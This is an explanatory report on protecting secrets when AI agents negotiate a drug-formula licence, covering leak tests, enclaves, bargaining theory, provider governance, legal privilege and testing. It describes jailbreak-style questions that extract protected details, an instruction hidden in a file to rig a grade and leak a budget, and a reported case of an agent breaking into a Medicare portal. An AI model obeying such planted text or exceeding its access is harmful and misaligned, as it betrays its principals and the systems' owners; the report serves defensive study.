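Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about short documents. They adapted the hostile questions from known methods for breaking models' safeguards to target the secrets in each document. The indirect ones asked the model to describe a protected detail or spell it out. The table shows how many answers revealed a protected detail, directly or in other words.

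| Type of question | Unprotected model | With special training | With training, monitor and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–2% | 6–12% | 0–2% |
| Hostile | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |

The unprotected model already ran inside an enclave, so the first column shows that an enclave does little to protect secrets from someone who is allowed to question the model. Training greatly reduced leaks under attack, but it made the models leak more often on ordinary questions. Output checks removed most of the remaining leaks.

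The defences had little effect on the quality of answers about the documents, lowering scores by 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on general knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. One model's score fell much more, from 0.78 to 0.64, on another task, which was to find the categories that several private collections had in common.

The delay is more noticeable. An answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds from the model alone, 10.5 to 11.8 seconds with the monitor, and about 40 seconds if the paraphraser had to rewrite it. These times are acceptable for companies that exchange a few offers a day. The signed records added less than 0.2% to the running time.

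Searching many records is slow because the model reads every record in a fixed order and makes a note on each. If the system opened only the records relevant to a question, the operator could learn something from which ones it opened. In tests, reading every record cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant one from 63% to 5%. At 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record, one question about all 400 trial participants would take about 13 to 21 minutes. The system can answer several parties' questions in a single pass, which reduces the time per question.

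The leak rates are harder to apply to the licence negotiation. The protected details in the tests were names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers found by a standard detection program. The system didn't protect details the program missed, and the researchers didn't count their disclosure, so they call the reported rates a lower bound. They also removed questions whose correct answer contained a protected detail. The manufacturer's most important questions are close to this excluded kind, because any honest assessment of the formula reflects what is in it.

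The test may also have missed leaks in disguised wording. Qwen3-8B served as both the monitor and the judge that counted indirect leaks, so the judge could miss the same leaks as the monitor. The count of direct leaks is more reliable because it came from a simple text search.

The researchers chose small models so that the model, monitor and paraphraser would fit on one GPU. Such models can answer questions about an encyclopaedia article, but a drug company shouldn't rely on them to value a compound. Larger models could run across several GPUs, but their leak rates would need new tests because the guarantee rests on experiments, not a proof.

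### Why inventors withhold ideas

The companies could replace the neutral model with their own agents, which would negotiate inside a shared enclave. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study this arrangement. It addresses an old problem in economics: a buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it.

Let v be the formula's value under a licence, and let a be the share of that value the drug company could earn without the manufacturer. Suppose the drug company discloses a part worth d and asks for a price P. The manufacturer gains d − P if it pays and d if it uses what it has seen without paying, so it doesn't pay. The drug company is left with a(v − d). This is largest when d = 0, so the company discloses nothing and keeps av. The manufacturer gets nothing, and the two lose the (1 − a)v they could have gained together.

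If the formula is worth £3.0 million under a licence and £2.0 million without one, then a = 2/3 and the lost gain is £1.0 million.

Inside the enclave, the manufacturer's agent may inspect the whole formula, but the program releases the formula and the payment together, and only if both agents accept a deal. Otherwise it deletes the formula and the conversation. The manufacturer can no longer take the formula without paying, so the drug company can safely let the manufacturer's agent see all of it.

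The agents then have to divide the gain. Let g be the drug company's share, which leaves the manufacturer (1 − a)v − g. A standard solution, Nash bargaining, chooses the g that maximises the product of the two shares:

g × [(1 − a)v − g].

The product is largest when the shares are equal, so g = (1 − a)v/2. The price is

P = av + (1 − a)v/2 = (1 + a)v/2,

or £2.5 million in this example. Both companies are £0.5 million better off than without a deal.

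The model exaggerates the original problem by assuming that the manufacturer always steals what it sees. In reality, patents, contracts and the wish for future business discourage theft. Still, a study of 1,600 start-ups cited in the paper found that many investment relationships never form because founders worry about imitation.

They also explain why the drug company can't solve the problem just by using zero-knowledge proofs to verify selected facts about the formula. A buyer expecting a forklift may ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and then receive an elephant. The manufacturer might get proof that the compound is stable at room temperature but never think to ask whether making it requires an explosive solvent. An agent that can inspect the whole file is more likely to notice the solvent. Proofs can also reveal too much, since just knowing that something is possible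 may help a competitor.

#### When agents make mistakes

An agent may offer the wrong price. To limit the damage, the manufacturer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the drug company's agent rejects any offer below its threshold. In one example, the drug company's fair share is 60% of an invention's value, and the most valuable invention is worth 1. The manufacturer's expected gain disappears once its agent's errors range up to 0.4 if there is no budget limit, or up to 0.6 if there is one.

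Stephenson and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that these rules preserve most of the gains from trade. In their own example, half of all deals fail, because errors are as likely to be negative as positive and any offer below the fair share ends the talks. Both companies still do better on average than they would without the enclave. Allowing the agents to correct a rejected offer would probably save many of the failed deals.

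#### When the enclave is not fully secure

Enclaves have flaws, and an operator can attack the hardware. To reduce this risk, the companies can split the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that any k of them together can rebuild it but fewer learn nothing. Suppose k providers conspire to steal a secret worth v and share it equally. If the chance of detection is p and each provider loses C when caught, the theft doesn't pay as long as

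(1 − p) × v/k ≤ p × C, or v ≤ kC × p/(1 − p).

The paper gives an example with five providers, any three of which can rebuild the secret. It puts the chance of detecting a single break-in at 0.5%, but assumes that larger conspiracies are much easier to notice, which gives p = 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. The limit is then 0.138 × C. The paper estimates C at $7.5 billion by assuming that a detected theft would destroy a provider's entire enclave business. On these assumptions, the arrangement can protect a secret worth about $1 billion.

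That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If each break-in has an independent 0.5% chance of detection, the limit falls to about $340 million. If the providers are small firms with $20 million each to lose, it falls to about $2.8 million, roughly the size of the licence payment, even with the paper's more favourable detection rate. A provider may also hold secrets from hundreds of negotiations at once. A single break-in could expose all of them, so the companies should compare the limit with the combined value of those secrets.

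### How agents behave when told they are in an enclave

The theory predicts that an inventor's agent will disclose everything inside a secure enclave. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. They told ten models that they represented an inventor, explained the reasoning of *NDAI*, and gave them a buyer's request for full technical details. Each model replied five times about each of ten inventions under each of four conditions, for 2,000 replies. Another model then scored how much of the invention each reply revealed.

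| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave, and messages may leak | 30% |
| It is in an enclave, with no evidence | 45% |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 47% |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check failed | 9% |

An unsupported claim in the prompt raised disclosure by about half. A successful check added almost nothing on average, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised disclosure from 24% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it from 75% to 22% for GPT-4o. A failed check reduced disclosure for all ten models.

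The researchers conclude that models can reliably detect danger but not safety, which overstates how well they detect danger. GPT-5.2 still revealed 44% of the invention after a failed check, and 59% when its instructions said that it was not in an enclave and that messages might leak. Revealing either share of a drug formula would do its owner severe harm.

Low disclosure is harder to interpret, because the test covered only the first reply to a stranger who had asked for everything, and a sensible negotiator might reveal details in stages even in a safe place. The models also received a simulated result rather than one from a real enclave, partly because the researchers could not have read the agents' messages inside a real one.

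Bottazzi and Park had earlier compared ordinary games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, with games in which the models could negotiate in a supposedly confidential setting. In the confidential games, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances.

A platform can have ordinary software, rather than the agent, check the attestation and supply the formula only if the check passes. An agent in an unsafe place then has nothing to reveal. Excessive caution is harder to fix. The company could instruct its agent to answer certain technical questions fully once the agent has the formula, but the company would have to test each model because models react so differently.

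### Improving a deal after signing

A neutral model can also help after the companies have agreed on a price. Stanford researchers Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with 344 people in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online service, and paired them as buyers and sellers of a fictional web domain.

Half of the pairs only negotiated. In the other half, after the pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It then used both interviews to propose a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both people accepted it. The researchers call the model an information fiduciary, after the legal idea of someone who must not use a confidence against the person who shared it.

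The timing matters because a secret can lose its bargaining value once the price is fixed. Suppose the drug company needs a quick deal because its funding runs out in March. If the manufacturer learned this during the talks, it could demand a lower price. After signing, the drug company can tell the neutral model about the deadline, and the model might propose earlier payment in return for something the manufacturer wants. If the manufacturer refuses, the original deal still stands.

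Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the pairs without the model. People with the model's help also rated their agreements fairer. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and mainly added other terms, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. All 75 proposals included such terms, compared with 12 of the original agreements.

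Earlier software for this purpose did much worse, though the results aren't directly comparable. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software relied on numerical preferences that people had stated before they negotiated, and the study used those preferences to measure improvement. Yang and Nyarko measured acceptance and satisfaction instead.

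Part of the gain in satisfaction may come from the interview itself, since the other pairs received no similar attention. The instructions also told people that the system looked for "win-win improvements", which may have encouraged them to accept. The stakes were a bonus of at most $3, and nobody had to carry out the agreement.

Nobody in the experiment tried to make the model reveal the other person's interview, and the researchers didn't report whether its proposals gave anything away. A proposal to complete the sale within a week, for example, suggests that someone is in a hurry. The design did limit the opportunities to extract secrets, because each person saw only one proposal and couldn't question the model about it. A platform for companies should keep those restrictions. It should also warn the companies that a secret revealed after signing may matter again when they renew the licence.

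### What permitted answers reveal

A system that always follows its rules can still reveal a secret if someone can use it often enough. Suppose the manufacturer learns only whether the budget it enters is at least as high as the drug company's minimum. It can then search for the minimum as a malicious host could, by entering false budgets that each halve the remaining range.

| Question | Budget entered | Answer | Possible minimum prices left |
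|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.11 million | Yes | 512 |
| 2 | £2.55 million | Yes | 256 |
| 3 | £1.27 million | No | 128 |
| 4 | £1.91 million | No | 64 |
| 5 | £2.23 million | Yes | 32 |
| 6 | £2.07 million | Yes | 16 |
| 7 | £1.99 million | No | 8 |
| 8 | £2.03 million | Yes | 4 |
| 9 | £2.01 million | Yes | 2 |
| 10 | £2.00 million | Yes | 1 |

Ten yes-or-no answers can identify the minimum exactly among 1,024 possible prices, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Neither a garbled circuit nor an enclave prevents this, since the companies agreed to allow every answer. In general, q answers with r options each can distinguish at most r^q possibilities. If the system gave a score from 1 to 10 instead, four answers could be enough.

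The companies should therefore allow only one price comparison, or a very small number. After three, the manufacturer would still have 128 possible prices left. The limit has to apply to each company, not each agent, or the manufacturer could register ten agents and ask one question through each. A model without memory can't count the comparisons, so separate software should do it. That software needs protection against an operator who restores an earlier copy to reset the count.

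Binding answers also discourage false budgets. If a "yes" commits both companies to the halfway price, a manufacturer that enters £5.11 million has to pay about £3.56 million, well over its real budget. But a manufacturer that enters too low a budget loses nothing if the answer is "no", so the companies still need to limit the number of questions.

Ordinary bargaining leaks in the same way, because each offer and concession is a clue to the limit behind it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding randomness to an agent's behaviour. The aim is differential privacy, which means that any observed series of offers S should be almost as likely with one secret limit m as with another, m′:

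Pr(S | m) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S | m′) + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less an observer can learn. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the method reduced how accurately an observer could infer the limit by 43% to 50%, and 90.4% of the negotiations still ended in a deal. The simulations used the paper's mathematical model of bargaining, so real agents may reveal more. Randomness suits a series of offers better than a single price comparison, where a wrong answer could end the talks or commit a company to a price it can't accept.

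Questions about the formula need stricter rules, because even a short answer can reveal something important. Three grades from 1 to 5 have 125 possible combinations, or about 7 bits, far too few to describe a compound. But a competent chemist could narrow the search with a single "yes" to "Does it contain fluorine?" The companies should agree on the exact questions before either submits a file, and leave out any that ask about the compound's structure.

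The files can also contain attacks. The drug company could hide an instruction in its formula file telling the model to give the compound a 5. It could also tell the model to give a 4 if the manufacturer's budget is above £2.5 million and a 3 otherwise, so that the grade would reveal whether the budget is above that amount. Duddu and He tested hostile questions but not documents written to manipulate the verdict. The model that grades the formula should therefore never receive the budget, and the program that compares prices should never receive the formula.

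## Choosing the provider and holding it to account

The two companies need someone to run the program that compares the prices and the model that grades the formula. They could hire a model company, a cloud company, an industry consortium, a public body, or several independent operators who must act together. Enclaves and encryption limit what any of these can do with the formula, but the choice of provider determines who would profit from a breach, who could punish it, and how many secrets one failure would expose.

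### Who could run the platform

| Provider | Incentives | Hold over the two companies | Ease of replacement | What one failure could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Earns fees, but may also gain from customers' data through training or rival products | Can cut off its own customers | Hard if the company has tuned its agent to one model | Stored prompts of all its customers |
| Cloud company | Earns rent whatever its machines process | Can suspend an account, but has no role in a dispute between customers | Fairly easy on standard enclaves, harder once the agent has weeks of stored memory | Many customers' machines, if they share the faulty software |
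| Industry consortium | Members all suffer from a scandal, but the largest may write the rules | Can fine or expel a member | Hard, because the counterparties have all joined | Members' secrets, and a map of who deals with whom |
| Public body | Makes no profit from data, but the state may want access to it | Legal powers, within one country | Very hard, and may take a new law | The secrets of a whole industry |
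| Several independent operators | Each gains little alone, but they could collude | Whatever the contract gives them | One at a time | Nothing readable, if no operator holds enough of the key |

A consortium is attractive because it can punish a cheating manufacturer, which a cloud company has no reason to do. But suppose 30 manufacturers set it up and divide the votes by turnover. If a small drug company later complains about one of them, its competitors and business partners will judge the case. A public body would be more neutral, and medicines regulators already receive confidential formulas from companies seeking approval. A foreign manufacturer might still hesitate to give its budget to another country's government.

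Several operators can divide a key so that any two of three can rebuild it. If each has an independent 2% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance that an intruder gets at least two shares is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%.

That is about a seventeenth of the risk with a single operator. The benefit depends on the operators being independent. If all three use the same processor, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that lets them break into it, the total risk rises to about 1.1%. The operators should therefore have different hardware and owners, and preferably work in different countries.

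For a single licence, the two companies can divide the work among providers. A cloud company could host the agent's enclave, a model company could supply the model inside it, and a firm with no interest in medicines could mediate. They can compare prices with a garbled circuit, which needs no provider. This takes more effort to set up than buying everything from one firm, but no provider then holds both sides' secrets and the means to use them.

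### What the model companies saw and kept

Two disputes in September 2026 concerned the incentives of model companies. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. In the other, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

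Neither report establishes that a company misused anything, and both appear in an article about a competitor's privacy product. The OpenAI case is still troubling for anyone with a formula to protect. A provider that stores customers' work and also does research in their field may be unable to prove that it didn't misuse that work, even if it behaved well. If a model company announced a similar compound a year after the licence talks, the drug company would not know whether its formula had been used.

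The Anthropic case shows a different risk, that a provider could change its terms after customers have come to depend on it. Nvidia could fall back on its own models, but a small drug company in the middle of a negotiation probably couldn't, so it needs a second model already tested with its agent.

### Legal privilege

When the head of licensing consults the company's lawyers, attorney-client privilege normally prevents an opponent in court from reading the exchange. Her conversations with an agent may not have this protection.

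In *United States v. Heppner*, a US federal judge ruled in February 2026 that privilege did not stop the government from reading a defendant's conversations with a chatbot (Rakoff, 2026). Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and the FBI later seized about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had put information they had given him into Claude, had meant to use the results to get their advice, and had then shared the results with them.

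| Requirement for privilege | The judge's reasoning | What might change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange is between a client and a lawyer | Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege requires a trusting human relationship | Lawyers direct the work, so that the AI system acts as their assistant |
| The exchange is confidential | Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and replies, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators | Terms that forbid all this, or an operator that cannot read the data |
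| The client wants legal advice | Heppner acted on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice | Written instructions from the lawyers |

Rakoff thought the third point might be a closer call. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might "arguably" have worked like a professional who assists a lawyer, and privilege can cover such people. Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but giving a lawyer an unprivileged document doesn't make it privileged. He also lost the privilege in anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into Claude.

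The work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation, did not protect the reports either. In Judge Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither requested the reports nor shaped them. A magistrate judge in the same district had earlier read the doctrine more broadly, but that decision did not bind Rakoff, and he disagreed with it.

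Commentators differ on how far the ruling reaches. The law firm Venable argues in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) that it is an overstatement to say that using AI automatically waives privilege, because the court applied ordinary principles. Another firm, Ogletree, stresses that Heppner used a consumer version of the tool on his own. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also reaches some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. These readings are compatible, because better terms would address the confidentiality concern, but an employee who asks a business chatbot for legal advice is still not talking to a lawyer. The law is also unsettled. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, another US ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same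 day.

Suppose the manufacturer's draft contains a clause about who owns later improvements to the medicine. If the head of licensing asks her negotiating agent what the clause means and pastes in an email from the company's lawyers, the manufacturer might obtain the exchange and the email in a later lawsuit. It would be safer for the lawyers to run a separate agent for legal questions, under their own written instructions, and to give the negotiating agent only the position it should take.

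Most of the negotiation involves no legal advice, so privilege would not cover it even if a person conducted it. Trade-secret law gives the formula more protection, but in both the United States and the United Kingdom it applies only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A company that had sent its formula to a service entitled to train on it would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

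### When a court orders the provider to keep data

A provider may also be unable to keep its promise to delete data. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright litigation brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. Those users were not parties to the litigation. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

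Rakoff quotes a later order from the same litigation, issued in January 2026, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to a platform and that the platform "retains in the normal course of its business". Users of a service that normally retains nothing would have a better argument, though a court might not accept it.

An operator that cannot read the data would solve some of these problems.

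| Problem | Effect of an operator that cannot read the data | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trains on the formula, or its staff read it | Prevents it | Flaws in the enclave |
| A court demands the prompts the provider has stored | The provider can hand over only encrypted data | The court can order the drug company, which has the keys, to produce the same material |
| A court orders the provider to start keeping logs | New software has a different hash, so the company's agent can refuse to connect | Records of who connected and when |
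| A judge finds that the exchange was not confidential | Gives the company a good answer | The judge may still want a lawyer in the conversation |
| The agent tells the manufacturer too much | None | The whole problem |
| The agent misbehaves and nobody notices | Makes it worse, because the provider can't search the logs | The company has to keep and read its own |

### A duty of loyalty

A contract covers only what its drafters foresaw. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a broader duty for companies that hold people's data, modelled on the duties of doctors and lawyers. He called such companies information fiduciaries. They would owe loyalty to those people even when no clause mentioned a particular use of the data. For example, an AI model provider that noticed many questions about one disease would not be allowed to use that pattern to plan its own medicine.

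In the debate that followed, as Yang and Nyarko summarise it, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a for-profit platform cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. If the platform earns money by exploiting data, loyalty to users means earning less. They also warned that the fiduciary label might do little except delay stronger regulation of how these companies are structured. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several principals, and that the objection confuses the duties of the firm, which owes loyalty to its users, with those of its managers, who owe their duties to the firm. A law firm, for example, may not sell its clients' secrets even though its managers want it to make money.

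Tuch's reply largely answers the claim that the two duties contradict each other. It is a weaker answer to the worry about incentives, because the firm may still profit from a breach that its users never discover. The drug company can reduce that worry by choosing a provider that doesn't also develop medicines or sell data about the industry.

A mediator with duties to both companies faces a conflict that does not arise with a platform's ordinary users. The companies are bargaining over £1.0 million, and whatever one gains the other loses, so the mediator cannot seek the best price for both. Its duties therefore have to be narrower than those of a lawyer with one client. It can keep each side's secrets, use them only for the agreed purpose, apply the same procedure to both sides and have no stake in the result.

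Even these duties can conflict. Suppose the mediator's model compares the full trial file with the summary that the manufacturer received, and finds a serious side effect that the summary omits. Honesty requires the mediator to tell the manufacturer, which would breach its duty of confidentiality. The companies should settle this before either submits a file. They might agree that the mediator will return the file to the drug company and refuse to issue a grade until the company corrects the summary. The refusal would alert the manufacturer that something was wrong, so the drug company has to accept that risk in advance.

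Yang and Nyarko think Khan and Pozen's objection has less force when an intermediary serves two people in a single transaction and makes no money from their information. Their own experiment had a further advantage, since the model stepped in only after the two sides had fixed a price. A commercial mediator would be less neutral. The manufacturer might negotiate 40 licences a year and the drug company only one, so the mediator would have more reason to please the manufacturer. If the mediator took a 1% commission on completed deals, it would earn £25,000 from a £2.5 million licence and nothing if the deal failed, so it would have a reason to push through a bad deal. A flat fee, half from each side and payable whatever happens, removes that incentive, but the mediator would still have more reason to please the manufacturer.

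### Fewer controls as shared rules fall away

A contract or a fiduciary duty helps only if it binds the party that causes the harm. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, as in the licence negotiation, the organisations share rules that they negotiate or that a mediating party sets. Open environments have no central authority, although participants may voluntarily adopt common standards.

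The same study identifies four practices that become harder from one tier to the next. Authorisation ensures that an agent acts with a principal's mandate, attribution traces an outcome to whoever caused it, oversight lets people follow and stop an agent's work, and evaluation tests whether the system is fit for its purpose. The table applies them to the drug company.

| | One organisation | Agreed federation | Open environment |
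|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The company's negotiator asks its own search agent for help | The negotiator deals with the manufacturer's agent | The search agent meets an unknown agent on a public website |
| Basis of trust | The company knows where each agent came from | The agreement and whoever administers it | Whatever the agent can verify, or nothing |
| Authorisation | The company sets every permission | Each company limits its own agent, and both agree on the credentials to show | The company can limit only its own agent |
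| Attribution | The company can read all its logs | A shared tamper-evident log, and a duty to explain | The company may never learn who ran the other agent |
| Oversight | Staff can stop any agent | Each side can stop its own, and the mediator can suspend either | The company can only break off contact |
| Evaluation | The company tests the whole system | Joint tests, if the agreement requires them | The company tests its own agent against simulated strangers |

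The tier depends on where a company deploys its agent, not on how capable the agent is. One task can pass through all three tiers within a minute. For example, the negotiator may receive an offer and ask the search agent to check a claim in it, and the search agent then goes to the open web. A sensible rule would be to keep the formula in the first tier until the companies have an agreement, release it in the second only under that agreement, and send nothing confidential into the third.

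Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent a failure from controls that limit its consequences. The drug company keeps many of its preventive controls in every tier, because it can always restrict its agent, label its data and encrypt its messages. Controls that limit the consequences mostly depend on other people. In a federation the company can have the manufacturer's agent suspended, demand the log or sue under the agreement, but on the open web it may not know whom to sue.

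### The Medicare portal

Organisations that use no agents can also lack an agreement to rely on when someone else's agent breaks into their systems. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal agent a research task about Australian spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at a health research institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of this in September.

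| Date, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told |

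OpenAI's email described a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had used it to read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and to create a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, had deleted anything, or had kept a way back in. It offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence.

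OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed report, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. It also promised money for cyber defence and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Earlier that month, after its agents targeted a wiki in a separate incident, OpenAI had argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events, Fortune (2026) reports.

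The lack of a standard explains some uncertainty about what to disclose, but it hardly explains why OpenAI used a public inbox. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) points out that OpenAI had staff and registered lobbyists in Australia who already knew how to reach ministers' offices. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate and OpenAI's later cooperation constructive. It also found that the government's procedures were better suited to malicious attacks than to a novel incident like this one, which helps explain why the news took nine days to reach senior officials.

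Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The review also recommended considering an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

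Stone counts 54 days from the break-in to its discovery and another 30 to the email, 84 in all. If a contract had required notice within three days of discovery, the agency would still have waited 57 days, longer than many licence negotiations last. The drug company's contract therefore needs both a deadline for notice and a duty to look for problems. If the provider can't read the agent's logs, the drug company has to do most of the looking itself.

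Stone also argues that the AI company holds almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs, and that disclosure should be a legal duty. Until it is, customers can write a disclosure duty into their contracts. Only legislation can help organisations that have no contract with the company, such as Services Australia.

### Terms to ask for

Compensation matters as well as notice. If a contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees of £30,000, the company can recover at most 6% of the £0.5 million that a leaked minimum price could cost it, and a far smaller share of the formula's value. A provider will probably refuse unlimited liability, but the company can ask for a higher limit for breaches of confidence, buy insurance or keep the formula on its own machines.

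The company should ask its providers to agree to the following terms:

- The provider and its subcontractors will not train on the company's data, let staff read it or use it to develop products.
- The contract lists everything the provider stores, including metadata, with the place and the deletion date.
- The provider gives 60 days' notice before it changes its retention rules, and the company may leave without a penalty.
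- If a court or authority demands the data or orders the provider to keep it, the provider tells the company first, wherever the law allows, so that the company can object.
- Agents that handle legal questions work under the written direction of the company's lawyers, and the provider owes those lawyers a duty of confidence.
- A mediator charges both sides the same flat fee, discloses its other business with either of them and never uses one side's secrets to help the other.
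- The party that can read the logs reviews them every week. The provider reports a suspected breach within 24 hours, by telephone to a named person, and sends the full account later.
- After a breach, the provider preserves the evidence and gives it to an investigator whom both sides accept.
- The limit on liability for a breach of confidence reflects the value of the secrets.
- When the contract ends, the provider returns the agent's memory in a form that another provider can use, and then destroys its own copies and keys.

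## Testing whether the guarantees hold

A provider can sign all of these terms and still run a platform that leaks, so each guarantee needs a test that the platform could fail. Before the drug company loads the real formula, it should run the whole negotiation with invented secrets and a tester who plays the manufacturer.

| Guarantee | Test | Evidence of a pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
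| Confidentiality where the agent runs | Plant invented secrets in prompts, memory and files, then search everything the operator's administrators can reach | No readable copy outside the enclave | An invented secret in a crash report or log |
| Confidentiality in what the agent sends | Run 3,000 varied exchanges, then let skilled attackers try | No invented secret reaches the wrong party | A secret arrives, even translated or as a hint |
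| Integrity | Change one character of the agent's program, swap the model, restore yesterday's memory | Attestation or the memory counter exposes each change, and no keys are released | The altered version receives a key |
| Authenticity | Replay last week's offer, and send one with a false certificate | The agent rejects both | The agent replies to either |
| Limited authority | Use a revoked token, request a patient record, try to accept £1.9 million | The platform refuses all three, the token within ten minutes of revocation | Any of them works |
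| Deletion | End the talks, destroy the keys, restart the machine and restore its backups | Nobody can read the invented secrets, and the agent can't recall them | A backup brings them back |
| Accountability | Remove a log entry, then ask an outsider to reconstruct the deal | Both companies notice the gap, and the outsider can name who sent what from the intact log | The shortened log looks valid |
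| Legal protection | Check the signed contract against the required terms, and rehearse a breach | The provider telephones the right person within 24 hours | The warning goes to a general inbox |

The company should set the pass marks before testing starts, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing result afterwards. Someone other than the provider should write the tests. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes such an arrangement for AI hardware. Lucid builds and repairs the system, while a government-funded institute writes the attack plan without showing it to Lucid. Before testing, the two sides agree on how to publish the results, including negative ones. The targets include repairing every flaw rated high or critical.

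### Marker secrets

A marker is an invented secret that appears nowhere else, so any copy outside its permitted place must come from a leak. A company might invent one compound for the agent's prompt, another for the agent's memory and a third for the formula file. If the second compound's name turns up in the provider's logs, the company knows the leak began in the memory. The markers should look like real secrets, since an agent may treat a file called "TEST SECRET 1" differently from a genuine formula.

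A text search finds exact copies, and software can look for common encodings, but a person or another model has to judge hints. Nguyen and Husain used five models as judges, four of which were also among the agents under test, so a model could grade its own transcripts. Bottazzi and Park scored disclosure with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of their ten negotiators. The drug company should use a judge other than the model being tested and have people read a sample of the exchanges in which the judge finds no disclosure.

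The judge also needs a clear list of what each recipient may learn. Bottazzi and Park first tried to build their test around a matchmaking app, but people's private profiles varied too much for them to score disclosures consistently.

A minimum price can't serve as a marker, because £2.0 million could appear in an offer even if nothing had leaked. The company can instead prepare two versions of its agent, with minimums of £2.0 million and £2.4 million, and ask the tester to guess which one is negotiating. A tester who learns nothing will be right about half the time, and in about 95% of tests with 400 negotiations will score between 45% and 55%. A score of 60% would therefore be strong evidence of a leak. An agent that can see its minimum while it bargains will probably fail to some degree. An agent that sees only the board's current offer should pass if both versions receive the same offers.

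### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent answers 3,000 independent test messages without a leak. If its true leak rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 0.1%. After n runs without a leak, this 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n. But a negotiation contains many messages, and at a leak rate of 0.1% per message, the chance of at least one leak in 500 messages is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%.

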